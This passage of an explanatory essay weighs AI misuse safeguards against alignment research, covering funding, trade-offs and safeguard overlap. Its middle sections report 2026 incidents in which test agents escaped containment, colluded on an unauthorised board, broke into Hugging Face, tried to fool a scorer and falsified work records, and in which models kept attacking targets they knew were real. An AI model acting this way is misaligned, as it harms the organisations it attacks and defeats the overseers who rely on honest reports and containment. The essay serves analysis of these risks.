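Which danger is greater also depends on how quickly AI progresses. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that faster science will bring humanity closer to knowing how to make a pathogen that could kill everyone, even if every AI model refuses to help with weapons. If AI produced a century of biological progress in ten years, someone could use the published knowledge without asking a model for anything forbidden.

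The essay argues that this danger would disappear only once a superintelligent AI could prevent anyone from making such a pathogen, which would require it to control nearly everything. Moving quickly from today's AI to superintelligence would therefore shorten the period of biological danger, but it would also raise the risk of AI takeover by leaving people little time to solve alignment.

The table illustrates this using GovAI's 1% annual chance of an epidemic as a stand-in for biological risk, although most such epidemics would not threaten extinction. The takeover figures are invented.

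| Time until superintelligence | Chance of an AI-assisted epidemic | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3% | 20% |
| 15 years | 14% | 8% |

The case for putting misuse safeguards before alignment research is weaker if AI progress is fast, because the safeguards would then have only a few years to prevent harm and alignment research would be extremely urgent. Slower progress would give both more time. Yieldthought explicitly assumed that progress would not be explosive, so someone who expects very fast progress has little reason to accept Yieldthought's conclusion.

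Critics of the essay replied that AI speeds up protection too. One argued that defenders with even a small lead could fix every software flaw Claude Mythos Preview could find. The slow pace of open-source repairs under Project Glasswing has since made this look optimistic. Another critic agreed that defenders would eventually win in cybersecurity but saw no assurance that they would in biology.

The second critic, who guessed that the internet had at least quadrupled the danger from engineered pathogens, also argued that the same reasoning would have justified shutting it down in 1995. Another commenter pointed out that developers can choose what to speed up, for example by building AI that detects new pathogens. This is the most useful reply because it offers a way to reduce biological risk without hurrying toward superintelligence, though it would probably only delay the danger.

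### A toy comparison

The arguments about severity and tractability come together in a simple calculation. For a given amount of money,

*harm prevented = probability of the disaster × loss if it happens × share of the risk removed*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that misuse has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 1, and that the money would cut this risk by a tenth. Takeover has a 5% chance and would be 20 times as bad, but the same money would cut that risk by only a hundredth.

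- Misuse safeguards: 0.10 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.01
- Alignment research: 0.05 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.01

The two come out equal, so a change in any one number decides the matter.

| Change | Harm prevented by misuse safeguards | Harm prevented by alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Misuse is twice as likely | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Two thirds of blocked attackers succeed with another model | 0.003 | 0.010 |
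| Takeover is 100 times as bad as misuse | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Alignment research cuts the risk by only 1 part in 500 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| AI development has only a one-third chance of reaching the takeover danger | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The last row assumes yieldthought's argument is strong enough to support the 5% figure. If the chance of reaching the danger were 90%, alignment research would still prevent 0.009, so the order of events would hardly matter.

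Severity could matter much more. At a 1% annual risk, the chance of an epidemic over ten years is about 9.6%, close to the 10% in the example. If a loss of 1 represents the 1.4 million deaths implied by GovAI's estimate, a loss of 20 represents 28 million deaths. A takeover that killed all 8 billion people would be a loss of about 5,700. Alignment research would then match misuse safeguards even if it removed only about 1/28,000 of the risk.

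That should make people suspicious of the calculation as well as worried about takeover. Nobody can tell whether a research project reduces a risk by one part in 28,000 or not at all, and almost any project looks worthwhile if the disaster it is meant to prevent is large enough. Supporters of alignment research need evidence that a particular project works, such as test results showing that its method makes agents behave better in situations they have not seen before. Supporters of misuse safeguards have more measurements, but those mostly show how long it takes to find a jailbreak, not how many attacks a safeguard prevents.

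The calculation also applies only to the next grant, and the best use of that grant changes as funders spend more. Suppose the first grant for misuse safeguards cuts the risk by a tenth, but a second, equal grant would cut the remaining risk by only a fiftieth. The second grant would prevent about 0.002 (0.09 × 1 × 0.02), while a first grant for alignment research would still prevent 0.01. A funder with two grants to make should then give one to each area, even if misuse is certain to come first.

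## Do misuse safeguards and alignment research help or hinder each other?

Choosing between misuse safeguards and alignment research is harder because money spent on one may also change the danger the other addresses. Some alignment research could make AI systems more useful to attackers, and some safeguards against attackers also restrain a system acting on its own.

### How alignment can help a malicious user

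Someone who wants an AI system to carry out a long, harmful plan needs it to follow instructions reliably at every step. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many alignment techniques make systems do this. They think catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because nobody could get the system to stick to a plan.

Their main example is learning from feedback, in which people or another AI system rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. Developers usually want the model to become helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make it a better assistant for anyone, including an attacker, so only the harmlessness training works against misuse, and fine-tuning can cheaply undo it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced one version of the method, acknowledges that it could also make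 "pernicious systems" easier to train.

Representation engineering changes a model's internal activations directly, for example to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power, but the same method can also make it less honest or more inclined to seek power. Another aim of alignment research is corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system's goals after building it. A thief or a dictator who gained control of such a system could change its goals too.

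An ordinary customer can attempt a jailbreak but can't access a model's activations. The trade-off is therefore most serious for misuse by people who control the model itself, such as its developers, a government that coerces them, or someone who has the weights.

How independently a system acts also matters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a superhuman agent that aims to resist misuse would mostly succeed, whereas a passive tool would work for anyone. Making such an agent less independent could then lower the risk of misalignment but raise the risk of misuse. This doesn't apply to today's weaker agents, because attackers can still redirect them, and a redirected agent can do more damage than a chatbot.

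### How strong is the case for a trade-off?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative". They discuss only a few techniques and report no experiment measuring how much easier a technique makes misuse. The attacks in Anthropic's September report fit their argument, since spies and criminals used a model trained to be helpful. But the attackers also needed the model's programming skill, so we can't tell from these cases how much its obedience contributed.

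A system aligned with everyone's interests would not help some people harm the rest, so the trade-off doesn't follow from the meaning of alignment either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this in principle but point out that anyone able to retrain the system could replace its goals with their own.

Another reason for doubt is that companies already have a commercial motive to make models follow instructions. If they would do this work anyway, an extra researcher studying, for example, how to detect deception may add very little to the risk of misuse.

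A technique that makes an AI takeover less likely can be worth using even if it makes misuse more likely. Suppose it lowers the chance of a takeover from 5% to 4% but raises the chance of a misuse disaster from 10% to 12% (these numbers are invented). If a takeover would be 20 times as bad as a misuse disaster, the technique prevents an expected loss equal to 0.20 misuse disasters (0.01 × 20) and causes an expected loss of 0.02. It would do more harm than good if the two disasters were equally bad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also do not want to abandon alignment.

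They would rather look for methods that avoid the problem. Robustness research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile, which would block jailbreaks without giving anyone finer control over the system's goals. The drawback is that people could not easily redirect a perfectly robust system that had started with bad goals. They also find AI control promising, which limits the harm a system can do even if its goals are wrong, because it doesn't depend on making the system obedient.

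Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want alignment papers to include a short assessment of how people might misuse the technique. They place more emphasis on social measures, such as outside risk assessments, legal liability, customer checks and less competitive pressure, because these can reduce one danger without increasing the other. Whether to publish model weights is a harder decision because publication can help both alignment researchers and attackers.

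### Does it matter who gave the order?

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) suggested dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them mainly by giving them tasks to carry out on their own. Once instructed, the agent may do the same things as one that decided to cause harm by itself.

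Ngo thinks the technical problems are similar too. Developers have to monitor users for misuse and the AI for misalignment, and they can do both with many of the same tools. An agent that hides its real aims until the right moment resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted to change its behaviour. A disguised message that one AI sends to make another misbehave is much like a jailbreak, though people usually write jailbreaks.

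Ngo thinks the size of a group matters more for policy than whether people or machines lead it. Publishing a model's weights might help terrorists make a biological weapon, but a military laboratory would have such models anyway, and publication might help others defend themselves against that laboratory. Ngo therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately, whoever is in charge.

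Ngo's argument is strongest for monitoring, because the developer has to notice a dangerous action before knowing who wanted it. It is weaker for refusals and customer verification, which apply at or before the first instruction, so they do little about an agent that goes wrong by itself. His term also fits some cases badly, such as a lone attacker who wants to kill people, not gain power.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind keep the distinction between misuse and misalignment because they call for different defences. They would limit misuse by restricting who can access dangerous capabilities. For misalignment, they would first try to train the system to have the right goals, and treat it as an untrusted insider in case that fails. Both plans use monitoring, and they would combine the defences where one incident involves both dangers.

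However, a developer can't use a shared monitor in quite the same way for misuse and misalignment. An agent trained to avoid setting off the monitor may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers might monitor an agent during training without using the results to train it.

### Which safeguards work against both?

| Safeguard | Against an outside attacker | Against a misaligned agent |
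|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The model declines requests that it recognises as harmful | Limited, because nobody has to ask for harm, though the same training may make the agent decline a harmful step |
| Classifiers | They block dangerous questions and answers | They can flag dangerous actions whoever wanted them, if the company runs them on the agent's work |
| Customer verification | It keeps some attackers from getting an account | Very little, because the customer may be honest |
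| Weight security | It stops outsiders and disloyal staff from copying the model | It makes it harder for the agent to copy itself elsewhere |
| Synthesis screening | Suppliers refuse dangerous orders | Suppliers refuse the same orders, unless the agent recruits a customer they trust |
| Software patching | It removes flaws that the attacker could use | It removes the same flaws, including those in the system that contains the agent |
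| Alignment research | It may strengthen refusals, but it can also make a stolen model more obedient | It tries to prevent unintended aims from developing |

Patching and synthesis screening overlap most with protection against misaligned AI, because securing the target or controlling the material works whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Weight security overlaps less, because an agent already running on the company's computers doesn't have to break in as a thief does. The security measures that help against such an agent are those designed against insiders, such as limits on how fast data can leave.

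How much classifiers help depends on where a company uses them. Companies designed them mainly to screen customers' requests, but in 2026 some of the most dangerous agents were running in the companies' own internal tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, including a research model it did not intend to release. It had turned off some safeguards so that they would not hide what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped that environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers.

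METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the break-in. No human attacker chose the target, or planned or directed the break-in.

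Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the board. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer lacked the check they were trying to get around.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused to take part. One hesitated to use Hugging Face's systems without permission, then went ahead after another agent told it to. The counts are approximate because METR's investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. It is clearer that the agents knew they were exceeding their task, because they wrote this in their reasoning.

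People still contributed to the failure. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. In late June, staff investigated an alert and advised that the test did not need to stop.

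Afterwards, OpenAI checked what its usual safeguards would have done:

- **Misuse classifiers.** They would have flagged the models' work as unsafe.
- **Instructions and surrounding software.** In early experiments, those that OpenAI gives its public products cut agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100.
- **Monitoring of reasoning.** The system that OpenAI had in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

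OpenAI made these findings itself, once it knew what to look for. The classifier result is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents' assigned task was to hack. A classifier that detects hacking would have flagged permitted work too, so it could not by itself have shown that the agents had gone beyond the test. Monitoring the agents' reasoning was better suited to that, and OpenAI now requires it for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

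OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. This is alignment research, but the second kind of training could help against misuse too, because a model that ignores unauthorised instructions from another agent might also ignore instructions that a criminal has planted on a web page.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

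The Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the tests. No attacker was involved here either, but people had told the models to break into a fictional target, so these cases differ from an agent inventing an attack for itself.

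The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and continued, reaching a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 noted that publishing malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published the software, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application, realised that the application was real and stopped. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that these were separate incidents, not a controlled comparison.

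All three models had their normal safety training but ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring. The training didn't prevent the attacks, probably because hacking was the assigned task and the models mostly mistook the targets for imaginary ones. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

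OpenAI later said that other incidents, involving AISI and Irregular, were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

### Failures of containment or of alignment?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. Some people take a similar view of the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, better isolation is the main remedy, and the incidents provide little evidence about whether AI systems will develop harmful aims.

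This argument is persuasive for Mythos 5, which was wrong about where it was. Its attack is closer to a mistake than to misalignment in DeepMind's scheme. The argument is less persuasive for Opus 4.7, and least persuasive for OpenAI's agents, many of which knew they were exceeding their task. OpenAI did not intend its agents to deceive a scorer, and it describes their actions as misaligned. Some agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their work, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

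So the evidence supports both explanations of the Hugging Face attack. Better containment would have stopped it, and better-aligned agents would not have attempted it. The evidence does not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or would have kept seeking it after the test. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

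In hacking, then, misuse and misalignment were both causing real break-ins by mid-2026. Nothing comparable has happened in biology.

The incidents also show a direct conflict between the two kinds of protection. A company has to test a model without the safeguards that limit it to find out how dangerous it would be in an attacker's hands, but a misaligned agent is least restrained during such a test. Anthropic concludes that test environments need to be as secure as any other system in which its models run. A company can also keep some safeguards on during a test, such as monitors that alert staff when an agent leaves its permitted area, because these don't interfere with measuring what the agent can do inside that area.

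## How are money and staff divided between the two?

No major funder or AI company publishes accounts that separate misuse safeguards from alignment research. Much of the work serves both, and "AI safety" budgets also cover other spending, such as policy and training courses. The available figures show roughly how much money there is and who provides it, but not the exact split.

### Charitable funders

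Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The table gives estimates from August 2026 for Coefficient and four other funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated interests within AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Broad |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Broad; mostly advises large donors |
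| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Broad; its donor favours restrictions on AI |

Some of these numbers are little better than guesses. Coefficient's 2025 total leaves out grants it did not publish. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced only $130 million in grants when the estimate was published. Longview's 2026 figure assumes the second half of the year will match the first. The table may also count some money twice, because funders sometimes give to one another.

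None of the totals separates misuse from alignment. The newest large funder, the OpenAI Foundation, leans towards misuse and resilience. Technical alignment may also receive less than the totals suggest. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy gave only about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Its giving may have grown much since then, so dividing that figure by the $400 million for 2025 would not give a reliable share.

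An analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants estimated that 86% of the money went to AI and 7.5% to biology. The analyst used the websites of 89 organisations to assign each to one or two subjects. Organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI received $28.2 million. Adding the full grants of all others that did some AI work raised the figure to $30.6 million. The analyst used the midpoint, $29.4 million of the $34.2 million total.

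AI received more than eleven times as much funding as biology, but this isn't the ratio of alignment funding to misuse funding, because the AI category could include both a group that tests whether chatbots help people make weapons and a group that lobbies for limits on data centres.

### The British government

Britain's October 2026 Budget shows the division more clearly because it names separate programmes. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces the first four in the table, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists the last.

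| Programme | Public money | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Biological attacks and natural outbreaks |
| AI Security Institute (AISI), additional funding | £120 million | Both misuse and misalignment |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Flaws in important computer systems |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber attacks |
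| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Incidents caused by rogue agents |

Biology and cyber defence receive £295 million of this £455 million, or about 65%. The unit for rogue agents receives 9%, and it investigates and responds to incidents rather than researching how to make agents reliable. But much of the cyber money would also help against a rogue agent, since neither people nor machines can exploit a flaw once it is repaired.

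Recent events may have strengthened the case for cyber spending. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Britain announced its package two days later, though it must have planned most of it before then.

The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit. The other £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. According to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the Lab will start by developing ways to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. So the Lab is mainly a resilience project, and it would be useful even if nobody used AI to make a weapon.

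OpenAI is providing the Lab with £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. None of this is cash. The Lab can't use credits to pay virologists or buy freezers, and the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. The Lab's real budget is therefore much closer to £100 million than to £300 million.

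AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that began in 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government promised a second round that summer. But by August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Transformer reports that ARIA, another British research agency, has a larger programme, Safeguarded AI, worth £59 million.

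Other governments spend much less. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI had £360 million of government backing, while its American counterpart would receive about $10 million this year. The British figure seems to cover several years, so the annual gap is smaller than it looks.

### Staff at Anthropic

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work. The moves had started in April, according to Fortune (2026), and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes them as temporary. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the engineers joined teams working on security, reliability and privacy. This was a large shift of labour into work that helps with both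 alignment and misuse, rather than from one to the other. Better security protects the model weights from thieves and makes it harder for an agent to escape.

Anthropic announced a second shift on 30 November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic did not say how many people each area would get.

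Even a full headcount would leave out part of the cost, because the computing OpenAI uses to monitor its agents could cost more than many researchers' salaries.

### What researchers want to see funded

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It identifies three kinds of research as critical after the past year's developments:

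- preventing misuse and preparing for it, especially cyber attacks, sexual abuse images and biochemical weapons;
- making open-weight models safer;
- testing and controlling AI systems that resist oversight.

The first two mainly concern misuse, and the third concerns misalignment. For biology, the contributors want more uplift studies, shared filters for training data, ways to remove dangerous knowledge so that retraining doesn't restore it, and DNA screening. For loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model detects them and hides what it can do.

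The 2026 edition also has a separate section on societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. It doesn't rank misuse against misalignment or say how much money each should get, so it supports funding work on both but doesn't support any particular split.

One of its conclusions is that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and the contributors think better methods will achieve little unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. For child sexual abuse images, they consider the science comparatively mature and see adoption as the main obstacle. This complicates any argument about research budgets, because an inspector who makes companies use a known safeguard might do more good than a researcher who invents another.

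### Why the current split doesn't show where to give next

Even if someone worked out the exact ratio of spending on misuse safeguards to spending on alignment research, a donor still wouldn't know where the next pound would help most. Disease surveillance needs laboratories and equipment in many places, while an alignment project may need a few salaries and some computing, so equal budgets would not mean equal effort. Some of the most useful measures also cost governments very little, such as a law requiring every DNA supplier to use free screening software.

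The donor needs to know which good projects have no money, and there is a little evidence on this for alignment. In the Alignment Project's first round, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and invited 101 to apply in full. It funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. Funding the other 41 at the same average would have cost about £18 million, roughly a ninth of what Britain is spending on its biosecurity initiative.

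This suggests that funders could have found recipients for more alignment money. That money might not have been well spent, though, because AISI may have turned down those 41 for good reasons. There are no equivalent figures for biosecurity proposals.

A staff shortage can also limit what money achieves. The August estimates list two people working on the OpenAI Foundation's AI grants and 70 at Coefficient Giving. If both funders spend what the estimates predict, each person at the OpenAI Foundation will be responsible for about $125 million, compared with $14 million at Coefficient. The foundation might therefore gain more from hiring someone to judge proposals than from having another $10 million to give away.

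### Who would pay anyway?

A donation achieves little if it pays for something a company would have bought for itself. As Greenblatt pointed out, companies have commercial reasons to prevent serious misuse of their own products. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so a company's reason to pay is weaker than society's:

*the company gains if cost < harm prevented × the company's share of that harm*

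*society gains if cost < harm prevented*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier and a programme to improve DNA screening each cost £10 million and each prevent £200 million of expected harm. The company would bear 10% of the harm that the classifier prevents, or £20 million, because its own model would be to blame, so it pays for the classifier. It would bear only 2% of the harm that screening prevents, or £4 million, so it leaves screening to somebody else. A £10 million donation to the classifier would therefore only save the company money, while the same donation to screening would prevent £200 million of expected harm that nobody would otherwise have prevented.

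As with screening, a company that pays for public health or the security of other people's computers helps its competitors as much as itself. This is a strong argument for governments and charities to concentrate on protections outside the AI companies.

Companies do contribute to some of these protections. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that DeepMind has formed more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups. The heads of several AI companies have asked the US government to make DNA screening compulsory, and Anthropic and OpenAI subsidise access for people who defend computer systems. But most of this help is the companies' own products, which also wins them users, and signing a letter costs almost nothing. Somebody else has to pay for masks, hospital laboratories and the volunteers who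 repair open-source software.

Commercial pressure can also improve a safeguard's accuracy. Anthropic's Fable 5 model launched with classifiers that blocked many ordinary biology questions. Hindustan Times reports that an update in August cut these false blocks by about 85%. Customers notice such blocks, so a company has good reason to fix them without a grant.

The argument is weaker for developers of open-weight models. Outsiders may never trace an attack to a downloaded copy, so these developers have less to lose. Donors and governments may therefore need to pay for research on filtering training data.

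### Do companies underpay for alignment?

Companies profit from making agents do what customers intend, because customers don't want agents that delete files or break into other companies. The Singapore Consensus names worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of agents. Companies have also given up valuable time for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted a six-week delay, and he called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

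The opposing case starts from failures that customers can't see, such as an agent misbehaving when it detects no monitoring. After its models' unauthorised break-ins, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and called the subject "unsettled science". Customers can't pay extra for better alignment, because even the seller can't measure it.

Caution can also hurt companies commercially. Anthropic warned investors in its filing for a stock-market listing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports. A company's own loss from an AI takeover would also be limited to what the company is worth, even though the takeover would harm everyone.

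Each argument holds for a different part of alignment. Companies probably spend enough on failures that annoy customers, and too little on deception, rare but disastrous behaviour, and systems that don't exist yet. Outside money should go to the work companies neglect, which in alignment means the second group of problems and in misuse prevention means DNA screening before another chatbot filter. Who would pay anyway is therefore not a reason to favour either field as a whole.

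### Which skills carry over

Misuse safeguards and alignment research compete for some people and not for others. Most of the first technical employees Anthropic reassigned to the two kinds of work came from teams that train and run its models. Somebody who can build a classifier for weapons questions can probably build one that monitors an agent for deception, since both involve collecting examples, training a model and looking for inputs that fool it. Experience attacking models, designing tests and securing computer systems is also useful in both fields.

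Biology skills transfer much less to alignment research. An expert in vaccine manufacturing, disease surveillance or DNA regulation would need years of retraining to study how a language model acquires its goals, and a machine-learning researcher can't run a virology laboratory. Some alignment work also needs skills equally far from machine learning. The Alignment Project has a neuroscientist among its advisers and accepts proposals from fields including computer science and cognitive science.

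Hiring an epidemiologist takes nobody away from alignment, even if the same donor pays for both. Misuse protection and alignment compete mainly for machine-learning and security engineers. When a company moves its best engineers from monitoring customers to monitoring its own agents, misuse protection may suffer even though the total safety budget has not changed.

### What data would settle it

Companies could start by reporting staff, money and computing under the same headings. Anthropic's safety roadmap already separates security, safeguards against misuse and alignment, but it gives no budget for any of them. Shared work such as monitoring would need its own heading. Otherwise, companies could count it toward whichever danger suited them at the time.

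Researchers would also have to measure what the money achieves. For DNA screening, an inspector could send disguised test orders before and after a grant and count how many suppliers filled them. For alignment, independent testers could compare how agents behave with and without a new training method. Economists could estimate what companies would have paid for anyway by comparing safety spending at companies that received outside support and similar companies that did not, but the comparison would be weak because there are so few leading developers.

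Even with these results, people would still disagree about how likely a takeover is and how bad it would be, and those judgments can outweigh everything else in a comparison of the two fields. The results would help more with choosing projects within each field. Funders could start by publishing, from their existing records, how many proposals they rejected in each field, what those would have cost and how highly reviewers rated them.
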